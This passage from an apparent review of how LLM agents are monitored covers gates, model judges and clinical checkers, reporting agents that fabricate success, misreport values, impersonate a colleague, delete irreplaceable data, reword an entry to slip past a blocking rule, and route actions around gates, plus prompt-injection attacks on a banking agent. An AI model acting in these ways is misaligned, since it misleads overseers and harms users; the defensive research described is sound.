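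*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* reports a similar gain from another gate on the same airline tasks. The gate refused 33 calls, 14 of them ineligible cancellations, and the success rate rose by 15 points. None of its rules would have blocked any of the 49 changes in the reference solutions, a useful check that the baggage gate above would presumably have failed.

Sankar and colleagues found no such gain with five Qwen models from 2026 on the airline, retail and telecom tasks combined. Success was 72.7% without the gate and 70.9% with a gate that explained its refusals, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gate stopped all the forbidden calls. Without it, the agents carried out at least 33, in 28 of roughly 1,390 runs. Success was 68.9% when the gate refused without giving a reason, so the explanations may help a little, but that difference was not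 significant either.

The measured rate of violations depends heavily on how the policy is read. Yu and colleagues found that 234 of the 353 changes (66.3%) their 26-billion-parameter agent made on the airline tasks broke the policy. Much of this comes from the rule that a customer must confirm each change. If one confirmation may cover a batch of changes, the rate falls to 36.8%. Under the stricter reading, their gate reduced violations to 3 of 116 changes.

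### Tools that already check

A gate adds little if the tool would have refused the call anyway. Reddy and colleagues used τ²-bench's retail desk as a control because its tools enforce many of their own conditions. A forbidden cancellation, for example, returns an error message and changes nothing. Adding gates reduced the number of successful runs on eight retail tasks from 40 to 37 out of 64. The drop is small enough to be chance, and much of it came from a bug that made a gate block corrected retries that the tool would have accepted.

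The other control was BFCL, a benchmark of tool calls in which bad calls generally return an error. A gate that checked whether the tool existed never triggered in 200 tasks, and the success rate barely changed (52.5% without the gate, 51.0% with it). The agents' typical mistakes there were calls that were out of order or did not fit the current state, which a format check does not test for.

But tools rarely enforce a whole policy. When Yu and colleagues applied their own gate to the retail desk, violations fell from 30.8% to 6.9% of changes. Whether a gate is redundant depends on the rule and the tool, so it makes sense to check what each tool already blocks before writing gates for it.

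### Rules that reject correct actions

The baggage gate shows how a sensible policy can become a bad rule. Yu and colleagues studied this problem by having a language model turn policy documents into candidate rules, then checking the rules for defects. They found that 29 of the 79 airline candidates and 7 of the 53 retail candidates named real tools but could not work as written.

One retail rule required the agent to authenticate the customer first. The extracted version blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools used for authentication, so the agent could never have used any tool. To detect this defect, the checker needs only a list of the tools that can satisfy each condition. It then removes those tools from the set that the rule blocks.

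Other defects appear only when a rule is tested on agents' actual behavior. Under the telecom policy, agents must check that a bill is overdue before they request payment. The extracted rule reversed this check and refused payment requests whenever a bill was overdue. To catch such mistakes, Yu and colleagues apply each rule to runs recorded before the gate existed and count how often it would have refused a call in a successful run. This rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition was correct for the tool that restores a suspended phone line, where it refused none of 44 calls. Yu and colleagues therefore test each combination of rule and tool separately.

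A formal proof can show that a gate follows its rules, but not that the rules match the written policy. Sankar and colleagues wrote their rules in Lean, a programming language for machine-checked proofs, and proved that the gate's decisions always match the formal meaning of the rules. But a language model drafted those rules from the written policy and people corrected them by hand, so the gate will enforce any misreading of the policy that remains in them.

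Even a rule that works as intended can reject legitimate actions. Yu and colleagues tested a banking agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that hide instructions in the documents an agent reads. One of their rules allows payments only to accounts that the user has named or has paid before. In 288 attacked runs, no money reached the attacker's account. But when a user asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, the rule blocked that payment too, because the account number appeared only in the file. The rule cannot distinguish an honest bill from a planted instruction when both supply an account number that the user has never mentioned.

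### Valid calls with the wrong value

The banking gate also let some wrong payments through. In 8 of the 288 attacked runs, the agent made the payment the attacker had asked for but sent it to somebody the user had paid before. The gate allowed these payments because its rule permits payments to known payees. They were wrong because the user had not asked for them, which the rule did not check.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) deliberately introduced errors of this kind. The agents answered questions and carried out tasks with simulated tools for weather, calendars and medical records. After an agent wrote its first tool call, a program changed one argument to another value the tool would accept. A request for the weather in London might become a request for Manchester, or an appointment might move by 180 days. The tool then ran the altered call and returned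 a normal result to the agent.

Gurram compared each altered run with an unaltered run of the same task by the same model. Across 1,085 pairs and seven models, the share of wrong outcomes rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. The effect was larger where the altered run made at least one call and none of its calls failed the format check. Agents had solved 277 of those tasks without the alteration but got 186 of the 277 wrong with it. It was rare for an agent to notice the odd result and repeat the call with the right value.

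The same system had a simple monitor whose first layer stopped a run at the second call that failed a format check or returned an error. This layer fired in 3.2% of 374 altered runs and in 3.5% of runs on the same tasks without the alteration. The alteration caused damage but no format failures or returned errors, so the layer's few alarms had other causes. The layer's paired discrimination, the measure that Mohammadi used for judges, is −0.3 points, or effectively zero.

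The experiment does not measure how often agents choose a wrong city themselves, because Gurram's program chose it for them. Error rates were high even in unaltered runs, partly because the set-up did not tell the agents what arguments the tools expected. But a check that looks only for malformed calls and error messages will pass any well-formed call that runs without an error, whichever model makes it.

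A monitor could catch many of these errors by comparing the city in the call with the city in the request. Gurram tested this on recorded runs and found that it separated altered from unaltered calls, though partly because the injector had changed the same values that the check compares. The check also requires the request to state the value, and a phrase like "the headphones" does not.

### Known failures and new ones

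People can write a check only for a failure they have thought of, so checks may accumulate over time as they think of more. *When Errors Become Narratives* describes a personal assistant in production that runs about 40 scheduled jobs. By the end of an eight-week study, it had 4,286 software tests and 827 further checks on its rules and configuration. Most of these examine the system around the agent rather than individual tool calls, so they are only analogous to gates.

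The operators reviewed the first 15 incidents and judged that the checks in place beforehand would not have fully prevented any of them, though there had been partial warning in 2 cases. In 12 cases, the failure involved something that no check had ever covered. In one incident, for example, the agent saved notes in a file whose name the surrounding software treated as special. Users got no visible reply to their messages for 13 hours, although every component worked as designed.

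They also judged that in 13 of the 15 cases (87%), the checks added after the incident would wholly or largely prevent the same kind of failure from happening again. After the incident with the notes, for instance, they blocked the agent's file tools from writing to any file with a special meaning.

The zero does not measure the tests' recall, because the study includes only failures that had gone unnoticed while every automatic indicator looked healthy. Any failure that the tests caught in time was therefore not among the 15. The 87% is a judgment about future repeats, not a count of repeats that the checks stopped. Both numbers come from one author's audit of his own system, which he carried out with the AI assistant that helped him build it.

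Even a check for a known failure may not be running. In the same system, 67 checks passed every time for months because a mismatch in field names had left them executing an empty piece of code. The operators found out when they deliberately broke something to test a new check and the check didn't catch it. They now test every check they add this way. A gate's owner can do the same by proposing a 160-dollar refund on a test order and confirming that the gate rejects it.

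### Actions that never reach the gate

A gate tests only the actions that pass through it. Suppose the shop's gate checks calls to the refund tool, but the support agent can also run programs. If the agent writes a short script that contacts the payment service directly, the gate receives no call to reject. The 160-dollar refund goes out even though the rule against it is correct and working.

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists the routes by which an agent's decision can take effect and the places where a company might put a check. To see which actions a check covers, the researchers run a fixed script of actions and compare the check's log with a record kept by the operating system. One arrangement combined a gateway in front of the tool servers with permission checks inside the agent's software. Every tool call went through a check, but direct network connections, file writes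 and newly started programs took effect without one.

Moving the check into the operating system covers more routes but provides less information. A gateway can identify a call as a refund of 160 dollars on a certain order. The operating system records that a program opened a file or contacted an address, without the tool's name or the conversation the action belonged to. From that record, a monitor might detect that a script had contacted the payment service, but it could not determine whether the refund was too large. Toyoda and colleagues therefore recommend combining checks in different places.

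An agent can also cause harm through its reply to the customer, which a gate on tool calls does not check. For example, if an agent promises a refund that the shop does not owe and never calls the refund tool, the gate has no tool call to check. Sankar and colleagues tested their gate against attacks whose harm lay in the text of the reply. In customer-service and travel tasks, these attacks succeeded in 30.2% of runs with the gate and 41.0% without it.

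## Where in a run an error shows

A gate reads one proposed call before it runs, but the evidence of an error may be in an earlier step, in the final state of the database or in something that happens later. A $160 refund on the wireless headphones leaves an overpayment in the database, where a monitor can find it afterward. If the agent refunds the right amount without checking the return period, the database looks the same as if it had checked, and only the record of steps shows the omission. The refund of the wired pair looks right in both the database and the record, and the error shows only if the customer writes back to complain.

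### Right outcomes reached by wrong steps

Benchmarks for agents mostly check the final result of a run. On τ-bench, the forerunner of τ²-bench, an agent succeeds mainly by leaving the database in the right state. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) examined how many of these successes also followed the right procedure. Three models attempted the airline and retail tasks four times each. GPT-5 then judged every run, including its own, using the written policy, the task's expected solution and the full transcript.

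The judge made four comparisons within each run:

- what the tools returned, against the data the agent reported to the customer
- the written policy, against what the agent said about it
- the written policy, against what the agent did
- what the agent claimed to have done, against the calls it made

It also judged whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and answered her questions. Each of these six tests gives a 1 for a pass and a 0 for a failure. The researchers multiplied a run's ordinary success score by all six results, so one failed test turns a success into a failure.

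| Model | Retail, final state | Retail, with procedure | Airline, final state | Airline, with procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 0.09 |

When procedural violations counted as failures, GPT-5's success rate on the retail tasks fell from 0.79 to 0.58, so about 27% of its successes contained a violation. The share of these tasks it solved in all four attempts fell from 0.58 to 0.24. Mistral-Large-3, which had scored higher than Kimi-K2-Thinking on the retail tasks, now scored lower.

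Many of these violations are false statements rather than wrong actions. Among the airline successes that the judge rejected, misstatements of the policy or the data made up 35% of GPT-5's violations, 65% of Kimi's and 55% of Mistral's. These misstatements don't appear in the final database because what the agent says to a customer doesn't change it. The score also weights all violations equally, so a small mistake in describing a baggage rule counts as much as a forbidden cancellation.

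Cao and colleagues checked by hand all 131 airline successes that the judge had rejected, and agreed with it in 94% to 95% of cases. In some of the other cases, the judge had wrongly rejected harmless wording, such as "forfeited" where the policy used "non-refundable". The check shows that the judge rarely rejected a clean success, but not how many violations it missed in the runs it passed, so the true rates could be lower still. The method also needs a written policy, so it cannot test for unwritten customs that experts follow.

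An agent can also pass a test while damaging something the test doesn't cover. In one run from *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, an agent ran out of disk space while building a software project and deleted the largest directory it could find. The project passed, but the directory had held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and weeks of computation were lost. A monitor reading the steps could have checked the deleted directory against the files the agent had created. Across all its runs, the study's audit found 65 unsafe actions, none of which the task required, and 75% were irreversible.

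### Checks skipped without harm

Sometimes an agent skips a required check and gets the right result anyway. Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel a booking and says she made it this morning. The policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. The agent cancels without checking the booking date, and because the customer told the truth, the database ends in the right state. If she had lied, the same steps would have led to a cancellation the policy forbids.

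Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Miss*, built a detector for such cases. It uses ToolGuard, an earlier system that turns a written policy into code for testing each change to the database. ToolGuard normally uses this code to block changes that break the policy, but the detector runs it on finished conversations. For each change the agent made, it runs the matching code with the same arguments. To check a cancellation, for example, the code has to look up the booking's date. The detector then searches the earlier part of the conversation for the same lookup, or for another that returned the same information, such as a list of all the customer's bookings. If it finds neither, the agent made the change without the information the policy required.

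Six models each produced 200 runs on a corrected version of the τ²-bench airline tasks. Of the runs in which an agent changed the database, between 8% and 17% ended in the right state although the agent had skipped a required lookup. Agents most often skipped checking a flight's status before moving a passenger onto it. The researchers had added the tool for that lookup to make every required check possible, so the rates might differ with the benchmark's original tools. In a separate clinic scenario, a customer mentioned being a Gold member while booking an appointment. Almost all the agents tested calculated the payment without looking up the membership.

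The detector's accuracy depends heavily on its search program. One of the researchers labeled about 400 runs by hand. A search program written by Claude Sonnet 4 found every skipped check and raised no false flags. One written by GPT-5.1-Codex also found every skipped check, but only 35% to 41% of its flags were correct, because it often missed lookups that were in the record. Rabinovich and colleagues chose the better program using these same runs, which contained only about 28 skipped checks, so its perfect score may not hold on other runs.

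A cancellation gate like the one from Reddy and colleagues would have allowed the cancellation, because the booking qualifies, and its log would not show that the agent had relied on the customer's word. Their read-before-write gate would have blocked the call. To catch this kind of fault, the monitor has to check the agent's steps as well as the facts about the booking.

### Steps that are missing

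A log has no entry for a step the agent didn't take, so a monitor can detect an omission only if it has a rule, a plan or an example showing that the step was expected. Without one, it can't tell that an eligibility check is missing from a run in which the agent issued a refund.

In *MANTRA*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) used procedural manuals to write such expectations for 285 tasks in six domains. In one task, an employee asks for a particular computer monitor, which the company has in stock. Under the manual, staff must check the inventory first and may order a new item only if there is none. The checks for this task therefore require the agent to call the inventory tool before it sends a warehouse worker to fetch the monitor, and they forbid a purchase order. If the monitor had been out of stock, a purchase order could have been the right action, so the checks must be based on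 the facts of the case as well as the manual.

Six models attempted each task five times and failed 10,895 checks in all. In 76% of these failures, the agent had not made a required call, or had not made a call that a rule about order depends on. For example, an agent might send the warehouse worker without ever making the call to look at the inventory, which should have come first.

A monitor that only looks for forbidden calls would have missed most of what these checks caught. But the 76% figure isn't the share of the agents' errors that were omissions, because one skipped call can fail several checks. Anand and colleagues also count a call as missing if the agent made it with the wrong arguments, such as looking up the stock of the wrong screen. The *figure* also depends on how many checks of each kind the tasks contain.

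The expectations can be wrong. A language model wrote the checks for each task and, separately, a formal description of when the manual permits each call. A solver, a program that searches for solutions to logical formulas, then looked for sequences of up to 16 calls on which the two conflicted, and the language model corrected one or the other. Of 703 generated tasks, 285 passed this process and a final review by the researchers. If the language model misread a passage the same way both times, the solver would find no conflict, though the researchers report no such case among the tasks they reviewed.

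When a monitor can flag an omission depends on when the step was due. If the agent must check the stock before placing an order, the monitor can flag a missing check as soon as the agent proposes the order. If the agent must send a receipt after a refund, the monitor must wait until the conversation ends or a deadline passes. In medicine, it may be a matter of judgment whether a skipped test was due at all.

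### The delay before an error shows

An error that does eventually show may show too late for anyone to fix it. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, measured this delay in agents that work through a computer's command line. The study covers 1,184 failed runs by seven models. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people reviewed each run and settled three times in it:

- The *decisive error* is the step that determined the failure, which the annotators chose with the whole run in front of them.
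- The *point of no recovery* is the step after which the agent never got back on course. It describes what happened in that run and does not prove that recovery was impossible.
- The *first visible sign* is the first output that reveals something is wrong.

In the paper's illustration, the agent makes an error at step 4 and could still correct it until step 7. It then works for another seven steps on a task it has already failed, and the problem first shows in its output at step 14.

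The delay was longer in one real run, in which GPT-5 had to build a website inside a Git repository. At step 2 it ran a command to move into the repository's folder. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent took the empty output to mean it had succeeded. By step 6 it had settled on the wrong folder, and it then wrote every page there. At step 23 it tried to save its work to the repository and got an error that the folder was not a Git repository.

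A monitor with access to the machine could have observed the error much earlier than step 23. After step 2, it could have used Git to check whether the current folder belonged to a repository. In this study, the first visible sign is the first one in the output of commands the agent happened to run, so it may appear long after a suitable check could first have detected the error.

The failed runs had a median length of 27 steps, and half had reached their decisive error by step 7. In runs where a visible sign appeared, its median position was about step 16. The median time for recovery was one step, and 39% of the runs had none, although in 239 runs it lasted more than ten steps. A sign can appear before the point of no recovery, while the agent can still use it.

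The last step of a failed run often shows no error. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, human labelers marked the final step as correct in 84.1% of failed coding and computer-use runs. An agent that has misunderstood its task can still save its files properly. The agent's final report may be misleading. Zhao and colleagues found that agents fabricated success in 26% of failed runs, and that 84% of the fabrication began at or after the point of no recovery.

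A mistake that shows late in a run is often a consequence of an earlier one. In the coding runs of *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, agents got 3% of steps wrong after a correct step and 40% after a wrong one. Two language models also classified the mistakes in the coding and computer-use runs as either new or resulting from earlier mistakes. New mistakes made up 58% of the mistakes in the first third of a run and 39% in the last third. A monitor that flags a rejected command near the end of a run may therefore detect a real problem but point to the wrong step.

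The same study found no single decisive mistake in about 43% of failed runs, where the failure built up gradually. Zhao and colleagues, however, assigned a decisive error to every failed run. Both groups took many of their command-line runs from the same published collection, so the difference probably comes in part from how they defined and labeled mistakes. A monitor that tests one step at a time may miss a failure that builds up over several weak decisions, because no single step is bad enough to flag.

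### Reading a run while it is under way

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a monitor could recognize failures in progress. They took 600 runs, half of which had failed, and cut each off at several points. They then showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 the steps up to the cut and asked whether the run had already passed the point of no recovery. In one version of the test they also gave it the task's name, and in the other they gave it both the name and the task's core requirements.

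With the name alone, it recognized 18.2% of the cases in which the run had passed that point. With the requirements, it recognized 28.8%. When it did raise a flag, it was right 82% of the time. The gain in recall varied with the cause of the failure:

| Cause of the decisive error | Recall, task name only | Recall, with requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the environment | 38% | 42% |
| Requirement that the agent ignored | 3% | 22% |
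| False assumption | 15% | 32% |
| Gap in the agent's capability | 12% | 30% |

Zhao and colleagues explain these differences by the distinction, described earlier, between self-revealing and specification-relative failures. When an agent keeps running into a missing program, for example, the failure is self-revealing. The output already shows the problem, so the requirements add little.

In one specification-relative failure, an agent was asked to create a shared folder at a given location. It saw a message that the program `sudo`, which grants administrator rights, was not installed, and wrongly concluded that it lacked permission to create the folder there. It created one under its own home directory instead, set the access rules and confirmed that they were right. A monitor that inspects this folder finds nothing wrong. To detect the error, the monitor needs the location the user asked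 for.

When the monitor was given the requirements, its rate of false alarms on early parts of successful runs stayed at 2% to 3%, so the requirements didn't simply make it more likely to flag any run on a hard task. This fits the limit on monitors described earlier, since the requirements give the monitor more information, which can help it tell faulty runs from correct ones. But it still missed more than 70% of the cases, including 78% of those where the agent had ignored a requirement that the monitor had been given.

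The monitor gave almost no early warning. Its median lead time was zero, so its flags typically came no earlier than the point of no recovery, and it flagged only 3.7% to 8.7% of failures before that point. This is partly because its task was to detect whether the run had already passed the point of no recovery, so even a perfect monitor would have had a lead time of zero. The test doesn't measure how well a monitor could detect the decisive error while the agent could still correct it. The monitor's 82% precision also comes from a sample in which half the runs failed. Where failures are rarer, a larger share of the flags would be false.

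Finding the error remains hard even after the run is over. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* had six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, read complete runs and name the step with the first mistake. The best of them named the exact step in 26.8% of failed coding runs and 32.3% of failed computer-use runs. Counting answers within three steps of the mistake raises the best scores to 49% and 54%. An approximate location may be enough for a person who then reads that part of the run closely, but not for a program that must undo one particular action.

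### Evidence that the agents did not use

An error may be detectable even if nobody detects it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator and renamed its account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to a different colleague, addressed to Alex, and for 81 turns reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The record contained the names of the person the agent was supposed to ask and the person it had written to, so a monitor could have compared them.

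Such evidence was common in the study's 95 failed runs. It appeared before the symptom in the 72% mentioned earlier, but agents seldom acted on it. In 32 runs, the evidence was already there when the error occurred. These errors went undetected even though the agents' own records contained enough evidence to question them. The refund of the wired headphones is different, because nothing in the orders or the request contradicts it.

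The 72% does not estimate the recall that a monitor could achieve. A language model annotated the runs knowing that they had failed, which makes it easier to pick out the observation that reveals the error. The researchers report no measure of the model's agreement with human annotators. The study also contains no successful runs for comparison. Successful runs may contain contradictory observations too, such as an outdated web page, and a monitor that reacted to every contradiction would then raise false alarms.

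Noticing a problem was often not enough to correct it. An agent, a tool or a verifier flagged something in 29 of the 95 runs, and in 34 runs some response followed, usually a new plan or another attempt. None of the responses fully removed the wrong belief or record, and 4 removed part of it. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the wrong belief, so the same problem recurred in another form. This result looks worse than agents' general record because the sample excludes successful runs, and a run in which the response worked would probably have succeeded.

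Zhao and colleagues compared failed runs with successful ones. Visible error signals appeared in 72% of the failed runs and 74% of the successful ones, so agents in both groups had nearly the same chance to notice a problem. Before the point of no recovery, agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of successful runs but only 37% of failed runs. Part of this gap follows from the definitions, since a run in which the agent responds well is less likely to fail. Even so, the gap suggests that in many failed runs the agent needed to respond better to the signals it already had.

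The environment's feedback after a mistake also seems to affect whether the agent can repair it. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, coding agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases, yet they solved the task 72% of the time because failing tests exposed mistakes the agents had missed. Computer-use agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks because they had no comparable test to confirm a repair. The paper presents these contrasts as directional because the samples were smaller.

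## Model judges and the choices that rules leave open

Suppose the customer with two pairs of headphones writes, "please refund the pair I have to charge every night." She means the wireless pair, but she gives no product name or order number. If the agent refunds the wired pair, the refund would still pass a gate that checks the amount, the owner and the return period. The shop could write a rule about charging, but customers can describe a product in countless ways, and each would need its own rule.

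A model judge has learned from its training text that wireless headphones need charging and wired ones usually don't, so it can compare the refund with the meaning of the request and catch an error that no written rule covers. If the customer had written only "the headphones", the judge would do no better than the gate, because nothing in the request or the orders would show which pair the customer meant.

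A judge can also apply written rules that are hard to turn into code. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a system in which a language model extracts the rules stated in an agent's instructions and model judges test the agent's runs against them. In one airline run from τ²-bench, a customer suspected she had booked some flights by mistake, and the agent canceled the two duplicates. The benchmark gave the run full marks, but AgentPex gave it 85 out of 100.

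Four times, the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which its instructions forbid. Code could detect this, but a monitor has to understand language to catch the agent telling the customer that her itinerary "now makes more sense", which breaks the rule against subjective comments. AgentPex also flagged the agent for not looking up the bookings again after the cancellations. That step came from a model's predicted plan for the task, so skipping it is weaker evidence of an error than breaking a stated rule.

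Model judges can be much more accurate than rules when harm depends on intent. *AgentTrust* (2026) reports a test consisting mainly of attacks of this kind, in which fixed rules were 48.1% accurate and four model judges were between 83.6% and 85.2% accurate. The gap may be smaller for an agent's ordinary mistakes, because an attacker can look for harmful actions that the rules permit.

### Eight kinds of clinical fault

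In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) compared rules and judges on the same planted faults. The tasks come mostly from MedAgentBench, a simulated hospital record system in which agents look up results and submit orders for drugs, tests and referrals. Ghafouri took 193 correct runs and used Mohammadi's method to make 416 copies with one fault each, covering eight types of fault.

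The benchmark's own grader checks each run's answers and orders against what the task requires. A separate rule checker uses the full run and the patient's record to test, for example, whether the agent selected the right patient, looked up the required laboratory result and calculated the right dose. Six open-weight models, with 8 to 120 billion parameters, served as judges and also read the full run. The table gives the share of faults that each method caught. "Average judge" is the mean of the six judges' results, and "majority" is the result of their vote.

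| Fault | Faulty runs | Grader | Rules | Average judge | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% | 99% | 100% |
| Order or lack of one contradicts a laboratory result | 60 | 100% | 100% | 78% | 85% |
| Skipped laboratory check | 38 | 0% | 100% | 95% | 95% |
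| Misreported value | 60 | 100% | 70% | 49% | 35% |
| Reports an order it never submitted | 60 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 100% | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| *All faults* | 416 | 91% | 71% | 84% | 87% |

A rule can catch a wrong patient by comparing two patient numbers. In a wrong-code fault, the agent submits a valid code for a different test, drug or referral from the one requested. The rules missed all 60 of these faults because no rule compared the code with the request. The judges could read both and caught most of them.

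The zero reflects the rules Ghafouri wrote, not a limit on what code can check. A table that linked each requested test to its code could presumably help catch many of these faults. But adding a rule can also cause false alarms. Mohammadi wrote a rule on the order of tool calls to catch a type of fault his checker had missed entirely. The new rule caught all 50 cases of that fault, but it also flagged 27 of the 47 agent-run cases that the checker had passed.

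In 38 runs, Ghafouri deleted the laboratory lookup that must come before an order and left the order and the final answer unchanged. The grader accepted all 38, but the rule checker caught all of them and a majority of the judges caught 36. The rule checker flagged only 9 of the 587 unaltered runs that the grader accepted. In each of those 9, the agent rightly placed no order but had not looked up the result that would justify the decision.

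Recall rose to 97% when Ghafouri counted a fault as caught if either the rules or a majority of the judges flagged it. One method or the other caught every fault in seven of the eight types, so the dozen or so faults that both missed must all have been misreported values. The grader caught those by checking them against the benchmark's answers, which a hospital would not have.

The judges had trouble catching misreported values even though they could see the correct value. Majority voting did worse than the average judge because a judge that catches a fault is outvoted when most of the others miss it. Ghafouri also reviewed 40 verdicts that wrongly passed a run. In nine of them, the judge acknowledged in its explanation that the reported value contradicted the record but still called the run safe.

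The overall percentages depend on how many faults of each type Ghafouri planted. Without the wrong codes, for example, the rules would have caught 83% of the faults instead of 71%. The study also cannot show how often the rules raise false alarms, because Ghafouri selected only correct runs that had passed them. The judges flagged 6% of the correct runs on average. Ghafouri estimates that if 1% of runs were faulty, only 25% of even the best judge's flags would be right.

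### What the clinical judges needed to see

Ghafouri repeated the test, showing the judges only the task and the final answer. The judges flagged 56% of the correct runs and could not tell faulty runs from correct ones. The limit on monitors predicts this result for the faults that left the answer unchanged.

Adding the agent's tool calls helped the judges tell faulty runs from correct ones, but they still flagged 39% of the correct runs. Adding the record system's responses raised paired discrimination by a further 39 points and cut the share of correct runs flagged to 7%. For misreported values, the gain was 64 points, because a judge without the responses has nothing to compare the reported value with.

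Adding the agent's reasoning to the judge's input did not improve the overall result, and it lowered paired discrimination on misreported values by 18 points. The reasoning may have made a wrong value look better supported than it was. Someone setting up a judge should therefore prioritize the records the agent consulted over the agent's account of them.

The planted faults conflict with the task, the patient's record or the required procedure, so a judge that sees the full run has evidence of each one. The study does not test choices like the refund of the wired pair, where the record supports the wrong action as well as the right one.

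### Errors in radiology records

Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested a model judge as part of a gate in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, using errors that agents made themselves. Six agents, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol, worked in a simulated German-language radiology department with invented patients. The agents recorded whether a finding had reached the treating doctor, drafted the radiology section for meetings on cancer treatment, and updated the status of recommended follow-up scans.

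There were 48 cases. In 43 of them, a second version added a plausible but misleading statement to an outside document. One transfer letter, for example, placed a collapsed lung on the left, while the department's own report placed it on the right. Each agent worked through all 91 versions under three set-ups, for a total of 1,638 runs:

- *Permissions only:* standard system checks, such as whether the agent's role allows the action and whether the patient matches.
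- *Rules:* the same checks and 11 fixed rules, such as that a cited report must exist, be current and belong to the same examination.
- *Rules and model checker:* the same rules, followed by a language model, Gemma-4-31B, that read each action the rules had passed and every document available to the agent. It checked whether the documents supported what the agent wanted to record and how certain the agent was about it.

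If a safeguard blocked an action, the agent received the reason and could revise the action up to twice. A program then compared the saved entries with a reference that neither the agent nor the checker could access.

Three radiologists had rated the severity of the typical error in each case beforehand. A high-severity error, such as recording the wrong side for a finding that needs treatment or falsely ruling out a condition, could immediately affect the patient's care. The table gives the share of runs with at least one high-severity error, averaged over the six agents, and the number of actions the safeguards blocked. A block was justified if the action would have broken the reference standard.

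| Set-up | Runs with a high-severity error | 95% confidence interval | Blocks | Justified blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% | 12.7% to 26.2% | None | None |
| Rules | 16.7% | 11.0% to 22.3% | 196 | 71 (36%) |
| Rules and model checker | 13.2% | 8.0% to 18.4% | 595 | 191 (32%) |

The rules alone lowered the error rate by 2.8 points, but the confidence interval runs from a reduction of 6.1 points to an increase of 0.5. Adding the checker lowered it by another 3.5 points (interval 0.7 to 6.3). Together, the two safeguards removed about a third of the high-severity errors, a reduction of 6.2 points (3.0 to 9.5). These averages come from an exploratory analysis. For each agent alone, the confidence interval for the overall effect included zero.

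The error rates also depend on what counts as severe. Some errors were rated high because the agent declared a task complete without filing a required request for clarification. Eminovic and colleagues tried counting these as medium if the agent had named the open issue. With permissions only, this lowered the rate for Gemma-4-31B as an agent from 21.9% to 8.3%. The safeguards then showed no benefit for it (10.4% with both). They report that, across the agents, the differences between the set-ups stayed similar.

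About two-thirds of the blocks stopped a correct action. With the rules alone, half of the unnecessary blocks (63 of 125) came from one rule, which rejected any claim about status that had no defined check. The agents' success rate did not fall detectably, because they could revise an action and try again. In a hospital, each of these blocks would require another attempt or take up a person's time.

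A high-severity error remained in 41 of the 170 runs that had at least one justified block. One agent used an outside scan from two days earlier to record that a patient definitely had no pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), and marked the entry as a final report. A rule blocked the entry because no final report existed. The agent then removed the word "final" and resubmitted the rest, and the unsupported statement went into the record.

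### Why the model checker missed errors

The agents opened the misleading documents in 83% of the relevant runs, whether or not a high-severity error followed. Of the seriously wrong statements in those runs, 58% cited the misleading document as a source. This suggests that the agents often misjudged the information rather than overlooked it.

In one case, a scan report recommended an MRI of a mass in the adrenal gland. A letter from the patient's doctor said that, according to the patient, another clinic had done the MRI and found nothing unusual, but that no report was available. The right action was to leave the follow-up open and ask for clarification. With permissions only, four of the six agents made a high-severity error, and three still did with both safeguards. The checker could read the letter and the department's policy, so it had evidence that the follow-up was not settled.

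Eminovic and colleagues also tested whether a more capable checker would help. They replaced Gemma-4-31B with Claude Sonnet 5.5 for the two agents they ran on their own computers. The rate of high-severity errors was 2.1 points higher than with the original checker, with an interval from 4.3 points lower to 8.4 points higher. The new checker blocked 135 actions instead of 240, and a similar share of its blocks was justified (28% versus 32%).

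The researchers conclude that the remaining errors are due more to convincing but misleading content than to the checker's ability. The evidence for this is weak because they tested only two agents and ran each case once. The interval is wide enough to include a useful improvement, and a different prompt might suit the stronger model better.

The benefit is much smaller than the 97% recall in the clinical study would suggest. The clinical study counted flagging an error as a success, while the radiology agents also had to correct the entry. The errors also differed, because Ghafouri introduced them by editing correct runs, while the radiology agents made their own, often after reading a document that the checker would also see.

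*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that agents' own failures were hard for judges as well. The study tested whether judges could tell real successes from runs in which the agent only appeared to have succeeded. On τ²-bench, no combination of model and prompt had an AUROC above 0.65, even when the judge received the full task specification. Good results on planted faults may therefore overstate how well a judge will do in practice.

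### Dividing the work

If checking a condition only requires comparing recorded values, code is usually a better choice than a model judge. In the clinical study, the rules caught every tenfold dosing error, while MedGemma, a judge tuned for medicine, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses. Code is also faster and cheaper.

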